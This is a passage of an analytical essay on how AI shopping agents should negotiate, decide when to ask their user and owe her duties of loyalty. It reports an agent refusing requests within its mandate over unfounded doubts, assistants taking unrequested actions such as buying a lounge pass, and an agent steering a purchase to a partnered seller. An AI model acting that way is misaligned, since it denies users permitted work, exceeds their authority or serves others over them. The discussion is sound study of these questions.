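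But the owners know which kind they have. Say the owner of a sound laptop won't sell for less than $520, while the owner of one with a failing battery would take $420. Any laptop on offer at $500 must then have a failing battery, and she would lose $40 by buying it. Offering $530 would bring in the sound laptops as well, but the agent couldn't tell them apart, so it would pay $530 for a laptop worth $510 on average. This problem is called adverse selection, because the sellers with the worst goods are the most willing to sell at a given price. The agent has to estimate what a laptop is worth given that its owner will sell at that price, and this can be much less than the average.

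People find this step surprisingly hard. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) studied it in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* with an exercise about buying a company, and Thaler (1988) describes the exercise and its results in *The Winner's Curse*. A share is worth between $0 and $100 to the current owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value when they decide whether to sell, but the buyer has to bid without knowing it.

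The buyer should bid nothing. The owners will accept a bid of $60, for example, only if the share is worth $60 or less to them. It is then worth $30 to them on average and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. Any other positive bid also loses money on average, because what the buyer gets is worth three quarters of the price. Yet more than 90% of subjects made a positive bid, whether or not they were playing for money. Most people reason that the share is worth $50 to the owners on average, and so $75 to the buyer, and they bid something in between. In a later study, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds and saw the result each time, and only five of them learned to bid a dollar or less.

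Charness and Levin, who ran an experiment to find out why people make this mistake, say a rational bidder would estimate what a laptop is worth on the assumption that its owner accepts the bid. A programmer can build that step into an agent, but the agent would still need some idea of how many laptops have bad batteries and what their owners would accept, neither of which is in the listing.

It may be better to change the deal. If the seller asking $530 lets the buyer return the laptop at no cost, she will keep it if it is sound, gaining $30, and send it back if it is bad. Half the laptops are sound, so she would gain $15 on average instead of losing $20. The right to return the laptop is therefore worth $35 to her, but an agent that bargained only over price would never ask for it.

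A related problem arises when an agent compares many listings. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their average guess at the value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner was usually someone who had badly overestimated the value. Similarly, an agent that scores fifty laptops and picks the best bargain is likely to pick one whose condition it has overrated. The more listings it compares, the more it should mark down the top-scoring one.

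### Rules in automated negotiation

Researchers were building software negotiators long before language models could negotiate, and they have tried many rules for when to accept an offer. Under the most common one, the agent accepts if the counterpart's offer is better than the one it is about to make. For example, if a buyer's agent is about to offer $545 and the seller asks for $540, the agent accepts because the seller's price is lower.

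The result depends on how the agent bids. An agent that never raises its offer may never accept anything, while one willing to go up to $600 will accept $590, because the rule doesn't include the buyer's outside option.

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, tested 102 versions of such rules. They combined each rule with bidding strategies from three of the best agents in a 2010 competition, then ran these combinations against the strategies of all seven competitors. Each rule went through 2,520 three-minute negotiations across four scenarios, one of them a laptop sale. A deal scored between 0 and 1, depending on how good it was for the agent.

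| The agent accepts if | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The offer scores at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.343 |
| The offer scores at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.619 |
| 95% of the time has passed | 100% | 0.648 |
| The offer at least matches its own next offer | 81% | 0.683 |
| The offer at least matches its own next offer or, in the last 2% of the time, the best recent offer | 100% | 0.762 |

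In the last rule, "recent" means a stretch of time as long as the time remaining. With one second to go, the agent looks at the offers from the previous second and assumes the next second won't bring a better one. This rule did better than the competitors' original acceptance rules, which averaged 0.737.

Failing to reach a deal scored zero in these tests, so any agreement was better than none, and agents did better by becoming less choosy near the deadline. But the laptop buyer can buy from a shop instead, and an agent that accepts any offer when time runs short will end up buying from the $590 seller.

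The ranking could change if the agents had something to fall back on. The strictest rule in the table reached a deal only 36% of the time, but those deals scored 0.952 on average. If walking away had been worth 0.7 instead of nothing, the same results would have averaged about 0.79, ahead of the best rule's 0.76. A designer could fix the best rule by making it refuse anything below 0.7, but somebody would have to supply or estimate that number, which is the user's walk-away point. Baarslag and colleagues add that if deals and outside options both lose value over time, an agent can do better by leaving before the deadline.

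A good outside option should also change what the agent proposes. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, give the example of Bo, who has time to suggest only one restaurant to a friend. Sushi is worth 0.9 to Bo, but the friend has only a 20% chance of agreeing to it. Fast food is worth 0.3, and the friend has a 90% chance of agreeing. If Bo gets nothing when the friend refuses, fast food is the better suggestion, with an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi is better, at 0.34 against 0.29. Similarly, an agent that knows about the shop has less to lose if the seller refuses, so it can open with a lower price.

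Florijn and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best sequence of proposals when the agent knows what its fallback is worth. They leave for future work the case where the agent gets its fallback only with some probability. If a risk-neutral agent is sure to get its fallback but unsure of its value, it could use the average value, provided it can't learn anything about that value from the seller's replies. The average is not enough if λ is above 1.

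### People, language models and Bayesian agents

Qian and colleagues compared an agent that calculates in this way with people and with language models. Their game had three players and two, three or four colors of chips, and each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other color, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players took turns proposing swaps, three each, and kept whatever value they had added to their chips by the end.

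The researchers recruited 216 people, who played for real money, and then ran the same games with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to what it can't see and updates them on new evidence. It considered every set of values the other players might have and proposed the swap with the highest expected gain, allowing for the chance that nobody would accept. When the others accepted or refused a swap, it ruled out any values that didn't fit their responses.

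The Bayesian agents did best, getting between 74% and 80% of the highest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o got between 54% and 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. People tended to offer even swaps. The language models were generous, sometimes offering five chips for one or proposing swaps that would lose them money, and the other models usually accepted. GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, though it often gave up chips early that it could have traded for more later.

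So an agent can have many offers rejected and still do well, which is some support for making ambitious offers. But we learn less from the experiment about walking away. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents earned their high score by trading with one another, and we don't know whether one of them would outbargain a person. They were also selective only about the swaps they proposed, and accepted any swap that gained them anything. A buyer's agent that did this would have taken the laptop at $550 instead of looking for another seller.

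The Bayesian agents also had an advantage over the laptop agent because they knew exactly what each chip was worth to them and what range the other players' values came from. Qian and colleagues wrote the program specifically for this game and see no reason to think that its behavior would carry over to real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust. Players who refused a deal lost only a turn. In a real purchase, a buyer who refuses may lose time, and some researchers now count that. Liang and Xu compared language models with a Bayesian benchmark in supply contracts and measured how much of the possible surplus the models kept after allowing for losses from delay.

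### If the estimate is wrong

The obvious risk is that the agent will misjudge the limit and act as if it were right. Suppose it treats the buyer's $700 budget as a sign of what a laptop is worth to her and estimates that her walk-away point is between $640 and $700. With λ = 4, the formula gives a cut-off of $660. The agent pays $590 without hesitation and would have paid $650, so the calculation has made it no better than an agent that treats the budget as the limit.

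Defenders of this approach reply that an agent that isn't sure should use a wider range, and that the formula will then make it more careful. If *m* is the middle of the range and *h* is half its width, the cut-off becomes:

*p*\* = *m* − *h*(√λ − 1)/(√λ + 1)

With λ = 4, the agent subtracts a third of *h* from the middle of the range. A range of $540 to $580 gives a cut-off of $553, the original range of $500 to $620 gives $540, and a range of $460 to $660 gives $527. In the case of the misread budget, an agent that recognized that a budget is weak evidence of the limit might have used a range of $500 to $700. It would have set its cut-off at $567 and refused the $590 offer.

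This reply is good only if λ is above 1. A risk-neutral agent considers only the middle of the range, so it would accept $590 if it thought her limit was somewhere between $500 and $700. If λ is below 1, more uncertainty makes the agent willing to pay more.

A wider range also protects the user only from bad deals. The neighbour's shop has sold out, and her walk-away point is $650. If her agent relies on an old listing at $600, it will use the same range as the original buyer's agent and refuse the $590 laptop, which costs her $60. Widening the range on both sides would lower the cut-off further and make the agent refuse even more good deals. An agent in this position needs better information, and checking whether the shop still has the laptop would help her more than any choice of λ.

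The agent also has to track how uncertain its estimate is, and many designs don't. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, describe an agent that starts with partial information about its user's preferences and searches for the one user model that fits that information best. A single best guess may be good enough if λ is 1, but for a more cautious user the agent would also need to estimate how far off the guess might be.

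Some evidence suggests that less confident forecasts can work better. Baarslag and Hindriks tested their method on counterparts whose future offers the agent had to predict, using two versions of the forecast. The first, a bell curve around the predicted offer, overestimated how far the other side would give way, so the agent held out for too much. The second treated every offer from zero up to an estimated maximum as equally likely, and it did significantly better. A user's limit may be harder to learn than a counterpart's offers, though, because the agent sees many offers in a negotiation and may never see the user's limit.

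Mistakes about sellers are easier to correct for that reason. McCall shows that a job seeker who overestimates the wages on offer will search for too long, and one who underestimates them will stop too soon or never start. The laptop agent could make the same mistake. If used laptops cost between $540 and $640, an agent holding out for $532 will never buy one, and will keep spending $5 on each new seller when the buyer should have gone straight to the shop. McCall's remedy is to revise the estimate as offers come in. If prices ran from $500 to $600, the chance of ten quotes in a row above $540 would be less than 1%, so after ten such quotes the agent should have revised its estimate. The agent can't learn from quotes how much the buyer minds the missing warranty, but it might learn this by asking her.

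## Third answer: the agent asks before it commits the user

When the seller stops at $590, the agent could message the buyer and let her decide. She would only have to judge one real offer, which is probably easier than working out beforehand the most she would ever pay, and the agent wouldn't have to guess her limit.

Lawyers already work this way when they settle lawsuits, that is, when they end them by agreement.

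### Settlement offers

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on a model from the American Bar Association. Rule 1.2(a) of that model, as given in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decision whether to settle. Under the official comment on Rule 1.4, printed by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it is, unless the client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to accept or reject it.

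These rules guard against both mistakes an agent can make. Rule 1.2 keeps the lawyer from accepting a bad deal in the client's name. Under Rule 1.4, the lawyer also can't quietly refuse a good one, which the client might otherwise never hear about, just as the laptop buyer may never hear about a seller her agent turned away.

There is good reason to leave the decision to settle to the client, even though a lawyer usually knows better what the case is worth. Suppose the client must choose between $80,000 now and an even chance of $200,000 in two years. The lawyer can estimate the odds, but the right choice also depends on the client's debts, her nerves and how much she wants her case heard in court. New York Legal Ethics' *Duty to Disclose All Settlement Offers* quotes a 1988 opinion in which a New York bar committee rejected the idea that the lawyer should be the first to decide whether an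 offer is in the client's "best interests".

The exception in Rule 1.4 covers limits the client has already stated. If a client says "take anything above $80,000", her lawyer may accept $85,000 without calling her. If she has said nothing, the lawyer has to ask. The laptop buyer's "My budget is $700" would hardly count as telling the agent in advance that $590 was acceptable, so an agent that followed the lawyers' rule would ask her.

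Some states' wording is stricter. Under Kansas courts' *1.4 Communication*, a lawyer must relay an offer to the client unless their earlier discussions made clear that it would be unacceptable. Missouri courts' *Supreme Court Rules* add that a client should hear how the matter stands even after delegating authority. That would help with limits that go out of date, since a buyer who heard that the shop had cut its price could lower her limit in time.

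A lawyer may get only a few offers in a case, though, while a laptop agent could get thirty in an afternoon. Anthropic has been considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, according to an October 2026 Financial Times report relayed by Colliander. At one extreme, the agents in its *Project Deal* closed deals without asking their users for approval.

### What an answer is worth

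How often the agent should ask depends on how much the answer is likely to benefit the buyer. Suppose the agent thinks her walk-away point is equally likely to be anywhere between $500 and $620, and a seller offers $550. If the agent accepts without asking, she gains $10 on average.

If the agent asks first and she answers correctly, she buys the laptop only when her walk-away point is above $550. The chance of that is 7 in 12, and her average gain when it happens is $35, so asking first is worth $20.42 to her on average. Her answer is therefore worth $10.42, the expected loss from the bad deals it prevents.

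If the agent asks first, she gains an average of (620 − *p*)²/240 at any price *p* in the range. Without asking, the agent would accept a price below $560, for an average gain of 560 − *p*, and refuse a price above it, so she would gain nothing.

| Offer | What the agent would do alone | Average gain without asking | Average gain if it asks | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $510 | Accept | $50.00 | $50.42 | $0.42 |
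| $530 | Accept | $30.00 | $33.75 | $3.75 |
| $550 | Accept | $10.00 | $20.42 | $10.42 |
| $560 | Either | $0 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $590 | Refuse | $0 | $3.75 | $3.75 |

The buyer's answer is worth most when the price is $560, where the agent has no basis for choosing, and very little near the ends of the range, where the agent is almost certainly right already. The agent should ask only if the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking. If an interruption is as bad for the buyer as losing $5, the agent should accept prices below $535, refuse prices above $585, and ask about those in between. It would then refuse the $590 laptop without consulting her. If an interruption is only as bad as losing $1, the agent should ask about prices from roughly $515 to $605, including the $590 offer.

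A buyer who minds losses more than missed gains should expect the agent to ask her more often. If losing a dollar matters as much to her as missing out on four, and an interruption still costs $5, the agent should accept a price without asking only if it is below $517.

The amount of money at stake also matters. At the middle of the range, the user's answer is worth one eighth of the range's width, or $500 for a used car with a range $4,000 wide. Answering a question about a car takes her little more time than answering one about a laptop. For a $12 phone case, the answer is worth so little that the agent should almost never ask.

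### When each question has a price

Researchers in automated negotiation have studied agents that can question their users but bother them by doing so. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding treat each possible deal as one of Weitzman's closed boxes. Asking the user about a deal opens its box, and the bother to her is the fee for opening it.

In their example, an agent is buying software for Alice and scores each outcome from 0 to 1 by its value to her. Going without the software scores 0.2, and each question the agent asks her lowers the score by 0.2. The supplier has made two offers. One could score anywhere from 0 to 1, and the other would score between 0.4 and 0.6. A third deal would score between 0.8 and 0.9, but there is a 50% chance that the supplier would reject it.

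The best plan is to ask Alice about the riskiest offer first. If she values it above 0.325, the agent should accept it and stop asking. Otherwise, it should ask about the third deal and propose that. It shouldn't ask about the safe offer, because it already knows roughly what she would say.

But this plan is best only under a strict rule in the model, which forbids the agent to propose or accept any deal it hasn't asked about. The rule guarantees that Alice never ends up with a deal worse than no deal, but here it lowers her average result. The plan gets her about 0.35 on average, after a deduction for the questions. If the agent took the safe offer without asking, she would get 0.5 on average and never less than 0.4.

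Baarslag and Gerding tested their method in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. It beat four simpler methods, including asking at random and asking about everything, across a wide range of question costs. When questions cost nothing, the agent did best by asking about every deal that might be better than what it already had. Once a question cost more than about 0.65, the agent did best by asking nothing and walking away, because the strict rule didn't let it accept a deal without asking.

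In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) drop the strict rule and have the agent ask only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of asking. Their example is a household energy agent that can propose two deals to a neighbor, one after the other. One deal has a known value to the user, and the other is worth between 0.5 and 1. The agent can ask the user whether the uncertain deal is worth more than 0.75.

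An agent may be very unsure what its user wants and still have no reason to ask her. Suppose the known deal is worth 0.6, and the uncertain deal is worth 0.875 on average if she answers yes to the agent's question and 0.625 if she answers no. The agent should propose the uncertain deal first either way, so the question is worth nothing. If the known deal were worth 0.7, a "no" would reverse the order and the question would have some value.

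In 2020, an international competition for negotiating software set this problem as its challenge. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes the setup, in which each agent started with a partial ranking of the possible deals and incurred a penalty for any further questions it asked its user.

### "I'll have to ask"

Telling the seller that it must ask the buyer first may help an agent bargain. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to concede, because the other side must then accept the terms offered or go without a deal. Suppose the buyer lets her agent accept any price up to $530 but requires it to ask above that. The seller wants $550 and would take $500 if pressed. The agent can truthfully say that it can agree to $530 now but would have to ask someone who might say no to $550. A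 seller who wants to sell the laptop today may well take the $530.

This works less well if the user is easy to reach. When the buyer can answer from her phone in ten seconds, the seller can reply, "Then ask her." He may also hold back his last concession until he hears her answer. An agent with orders it could not change would have more of the strength Schelling described.

Bluffing about needing permission is riskier for the agent than bluffing about price. *Office of the General Counsel*, an article on legal ethics, explains that American lawyers may bluff about what a client would accept, because by convention such talk isn't a statement of material fact. That convention may not cover a false claim to have no authority. An agent that really does have to ask avoids this problem, and if it says so, the seller will find it harder to claim later that he thought it could commit the user.

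But the offer may be gone by the time she answers. At $550, where the answer is worth a lot, the agent should still ask unless there is more than a 51% chance of losing the laptop while it waits. At $510, even a 1% chance is too much, because the agent would risk an average gain of $50 for an answer worth 42 cents. At $590, the agent has nothing to lose by waiting, since it would otherwise refuse.

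A seller may invent a deadline to stop the agent from asking. The agent can test the deadline by asking him to hold the laptop for an hour, or by agreeing to the price subject to the buyer's approval. Some markets move too fast for either approach. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* gives the example of neighbors' agents trading electricity too quickly for people to take part.

### People who approve without reading

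All these calculations assume that the user thinks about the question and answers it correctly. The main objection to asking is that she often won't, and there is now a lot of evidence for this.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But an experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

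Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, people who miss a clearly dangerous command may also fail to notice that a laptop is overpriced.

An automatic check helps the laptop buyer less. Wiping a database is bad for almost anyone, but paying $590 for a laptop is a bad deal for her and a good one for her neighbour. To distinguish the two cases, the check would need each buyer's walk-away point, which the agent was going to ask for.

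Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise an assistant doing everyday errands through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action and approved 40% of these unrequested actions. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about spending money. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. They approved the lounge pass 61% of the time, compared with 32% in the group that reviewed everything.

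The people with rules saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved more of the ones they should have questioned. This suggests that asking less often isn't enough. Setting a rule may have made them feel protected, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't isolate the cause. It also involved no real money, and some participants may have approved a lounge pass because they wanted one.

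Careless approvals can do more harm when an agent learns from them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. If the buyer taps "yes" on three overpriced gadgets because she is busy, an agent that infers her price limits from those approvals will pay too much for the fourth and may not ask her first.

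### Asking better questions

Defenders of asking can reply that most of these requests were badly designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that display the prompt "Allow this action?" with no context, so the user has to guess.

One remedy is to group decisions together. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People seem willing to push back when they see a whole course of action, though plans may also be wrong more often than single requests. The laptop agent could collect offers until the evening and show its user the best three beside the shop's price, though it might lose some offers by waiting.

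The agent could also ask her at the start how much cheaper than the shop a used one would have to be, so that its limit changes with the shop's price. Asking early also avoids wasted work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming during a task with confirming once at the end, using errands such as filling a shopping cart. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred to confirm along the way.

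The value-of-asking rule is another remedy, because it limits questions to close calls. If each interruption costs the user $5 and offers are spread evenly over the range, the agent would check 42% of them with the user. Approving an offer without thinking also does less harm when the agent has already turned down the worst prices. Few products work like this. The *Reframing* review found that screening requests by risk was still confined to research.

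The agent can also show her what she needs to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. When the screen showed only a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Adding the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done lowered that to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts around a short statement of the consequence lowered it to 24.2%, though this further drop could be chance. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the best screen and 16 with the plainest.

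When the agent asks the laptop buyer to approve a deal, repeating her instructions could backfire. "Pay $590? Your budget is $700" makes the deal look like a bargain. The agent could instead ask, "Pay $590, or get the same model from the shop for $600 with a warranty?" This question is about as short and lets her compare the offer with her outside option.

Even the better screen leaves a lot of mistakes. Suppose the buyer made errors at the rates Hossain and colleagues found, approving 92% of good deals and 55% of bad ones with the plain prompt, and 86% and 24% with the best one. At $550, the answer would then be worth about $3 with the plain prompt and $5 with the better one, instead of $10.42. At $590, asking would do harm. Refusing leaves her no worse off, whereas asking would cost her $15 on average with the plain prompt and $5 with the better one, because she would approve too many bad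 deals. (These rates come from requests such as sending the wrong file, and she may be better at spotting a bad price.)

For a user like this, the agent should ask about deals it is inclined to accept and refuse the ones it thinks are bad without asking. The neighbour would then lose the $590 laptop without knowing it. The agent could reduce that risk by sending her a short list of the offers it has refused, which she can ignore if nothing looks wrong. If she sees $590 on the list and replies that her shop has sold out, the agent can go back to the seller, who may still have the laptop.

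## Fourth answer: the agent refuses or warns against a harmful deal even within the limit

An agent can stay within the buyer's limit, and even get her approval for the price, but still leave her with a bad deal. Suppose she has worked out that her walk-away point is $560 and told her agent to go no higher. A seller offers the laptop for $540 with a support plan that costs $15 a month and renews automatically until she cancels it.

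At $540, the laptop alone leaves her $20 better off than buying from the shop would. If she has no use for the plan, she is $10 worse off after two monthly payments and $160 worse off after a year. If she has a one-in-four chance each month of spotting the charge and cancelling, she will make four payments on average and end up $40 worse off.

A price cap of $560 lets this deal through. AP2's item check would stop it if the seller listed the plan as a separate item, but not if the plan appeared only in the terms of sale. She could change her limit to "$560 including all charges for two years", which would catch the plan but not a clause that took away her right to return a faulty laptop. On the fourth view, she shouldn't have to anticipate every harmful term. The agent should notice that the plan makes this deal worse than the shop's, and at least tell her before it signs.

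### Duties besides obedience

Supporters of this view point out that agents owe duties beyond obedience, the duty that the case for stated limits relies on. Under § 8.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Section 8.08 adds a duty to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances. DeMott, the reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement, summarizes § 8.11 in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) as a duty to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent has reason to know she would want.

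A careful human agent would read the terms of sale, find the plan, and tell the buyer about it. An agent who paid $540 without mentioning the plan would have obeyed her limit but still failed her. That agent may also have exceeded their authority, since she asked for a laptop, not a subscription. The agent who could buy Paul's gaming books but not sign the arbitration clause was in much the same position.

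So part of the fourth answer follows from reading the mandate sensibly, but *Law Informs Code* (2022) gives a reason to go further. It argues that a duty of loyalty would add something even to a complete contract, because contract law assumes that the parties are roughly equal, while an AI agent may have far more information and computing power than its user. The buyer could write a ten-page mandate and still have less information about support plans than the agent.

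### What a price limit misses

| Kind of harm | In the laptop case | What the agent could do first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden terms | The terms of sale include the $15 plan | Ask the seller to drop it |
| Irreversible commitment | The seller wants full payment now and allows no returns | Wait for the buyer's confirmation |
| Fraud | The seller asks only $400 but wants it in gift cards | Refuse and tell her why |
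| Unlawful terms | The seller wants a receipt with a false price on it | Refuse that term |
| A need she forgot to mention | The laptop can't run a program she needs for a course | Tell her before buying |

Asking the seller to drop the plan may be enough. If he agrees but raises his price to $555 to make up for it, the buyer is still $5 better off than with the shop.

A price limit makes the problem of fraud worse, because the lower the price, the better the laptop looks. A real laptop at $400 would leave her $160 better off, while a fake listing would cost her $400. If *q* is the chance of fraud, a risk-neutral agent should refuse when 400*q* is greater than 160(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 29%. If losing a dollar matters as much to her as missing out on a gain of four dollars, the cut-off falls to about 9%. The agent may also be able to reduce the risk by getting the seller to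 let her inspect the laptop and pay on pickup, so that she doesn't pay $400 for a laptop that doesn't exist.

Forgotten needs are harder to catch because the agent has to know about them. It might find the course program in her email, but only if she has given it access. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), warns that an agent with access across a user's accounts can also infer things the user never disclosed, such as illness or financial distress. She might prefer an agent that knows less about her, even if it occasionally buys the wrong laptop.

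### Brokers and advisers

American stockbrokers already have to do more than keep a customer's price under the limit. FINRA, the body that oversees them, sets out a duty of best execution in *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*. Brokers must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security, so that the customer's price is as favorable as possible under prevailing conditions. If a customer is willing to pay $50 for a share that one market offers at $48 and another at $49, the limit doesn't excuse a broker who pays $49 without checking for a better price.

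Whether a broker was diligent depends partly on how many markets it checked and how easy it was to get a quote. For securities with few quotes, FINRA expects brokers to look for other evidence of the price, such as earlier trades. An agent buying a used laptop could similarly check recent sales.

But best execution covers how a broker carries out a trade, not whether the trade is a good idea. A broker who gets the lowest available price for a terrible stock has complied. The customer can also narrow the duty by telling the broker, unprompted, to use a particular market. The broker then doesn't have to look beyond that market.

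The rules on advice are closer to the fourth answer. Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule in force since 2020, requires brokers who recommend an investment to an ordinary customer to act in her best interest and not put their own interests first. It generally doesn't cover an investment she chose herself and only asked the broker to buy. An AI agent that picks a laptop out of fifty listings and then buys it is acting as both adviser and buyer, so its maker would have trouble arguing that it only carries out orders.

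### Proposals for AI agents

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) proposed fiduciary duty, the legal obligations of people such as trustees and lawyers, as a standard for AI agents in general. Software can't owe a legal duty or pay damages, so someone else has to. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman write for designers whose systems are run by people or companies that already have such duties, and describe an AI that upholds its operator's duties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the duties to developers and treats finding out what a good decision requires as part of care.

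Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, and prevent it from steering a user toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm her. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she agreed to other uses. The agent would need her consent before taking some high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only the task she had delegated, and would start with fields such as healthcare and finance, so it might not apply to the purchase of a used laptop at first.

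Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, proposes that companies accept the duties by contract without waiting for Congress. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted them. All four made users bear most of the risk of relying on the product. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers need that to protect their clients' secrets. So a company can take on limited duties of this kind when its customers insist.

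Testers can also check whether an agent fulfills its contractual duties. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a contract setting out its duties and ran it through 47 scenarios. The model offered the user a chance to confirm in all of them. It also passed all three tests of whether a seller's payment influenced it, but three tests are far too few to establish that a model is immune to kickbacks.

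This work is part of the Loyal Agents initiative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes the initiative as a collaboration with Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* says a loyal shopping agent should resist hidden kickbacks and act in ways the user can understand. Consumer Reports also plans to test benchmarks for loyalty.

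In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted briefly with Claude about their taste in books and then sent agents to trade for them. According to Colliander, the researchers compare these agents with human ones. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. *Project Swap* says that AI agents may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

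The two tests would catch different failures. An examiner could certify a model by giving it a hundred invented deals, some with a $15 plan buried in the terms, and counting how many it flagged. A model could pass that exam and still have no information about this buyer's preferences. To test how well the agent predicts them, the company could ask her to rank a few sample offers and compare her ranking with the agent's, much as Project Swap did with books. She would probably put up with this for a car or a salary negotiation, but not for every small purchase, such as a phone case.

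### When she wants the deal anyway

The obvious objection is paternalism. The neighbour, whose walk-away point is $650, isn't good with computers and would happily pay $25 a month for support. For her, $540 with the plan is an excellent deal. An agent that refused it for her own good would cost her at least $110.

Supporters of fiduciary duties disagree about what loyalty means. For Benthall and Shekman, a loyal AI is aligned with the principal's "assessed best interests", so someone has to assess what those interests are. DeMott argues that an agent is an extension of the principal. Some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, stand in for the people they serve and decide what is best for them, but an agent has to interpret its instructions as the principal would currently wish. On DeMott's account, an agent that knows the neighbour wants the plan should not refuse it.

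DeMott's account suits a shopping agent better, because the buyer can still answer messages and change her mind, and it is her money. But this doesn't mean the agent should keep quiet about the plan, since she can't have a wish about a term she has never heard of.

A related worry is that the agent will act on its own values. The Restatement requires an agent to obey lawful instructions, but LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a textbook chapter, excuses an agent from any that are "illegal or unethical". "Unethical" could cover many refusals, such as an AI agent declining to buy a leather laptop case or to deal with a company whose labor record it considers poor. If a human agent refused, the buyer could hire another, but one model may bargain for millions of people, and its refusals would limit what all of them could buy. For ordinary purchases, the Restatement's narrower exception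 seems safer.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents told to be loyal become too reluctant to act. GPT-4o mini failed seven of Greenwood's 40 consumer scenarios, as judged by a second language model. In some of these, the agent refused a request that was within its mandate, citing doubts about its authority that nothing in the scenario justified. Newer models may do better, but a longer list of duties gives any agent more reasons to refuse.

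The best reply to all this is that the agent has milder options than refusing. It can warn the buyer about the plan and go ahead unless she objects within, say, an hour. Or it can hold the deal and sign only if she says yes. These differ mainly in what happens if she doesn't see the message. After a warning, she gets the laptop and the plan, and loses $40 on average. If the agent holds the deal, she gets neither and can still go to the shop. The neighbour does better with a warning, because she could lose a very good laptop if the agent holds the deal.

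The agent should therefore consider how easily she could undo the mistake. If she can cancel the plan at any time and has authorized the agent to cancel it for her, the agent could buy the laptop, pay for one month and cancel, leaving her $5 better off than with the shop. A warning is enough in that case. If the plan ties her in for two years, the agent should hold the deal.

It makes sense for the agent to refuse outright to sign the false receipt, which she has no right to ask of it, or to buy from listings that are very likely fraudulent. Asking her doesn't reliably protect her from fraud, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 24% of bad requests even with the best screen. In other cases, if she has heard about the problem and still wants the deal, the agent should go ahead. If it won't, it should tell her promptly so that she can buy the laptop herself.

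### When the seller pays the agent

An agent's power to warn a user helps her only if the agent acts in her interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example in which a user wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within her limit, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

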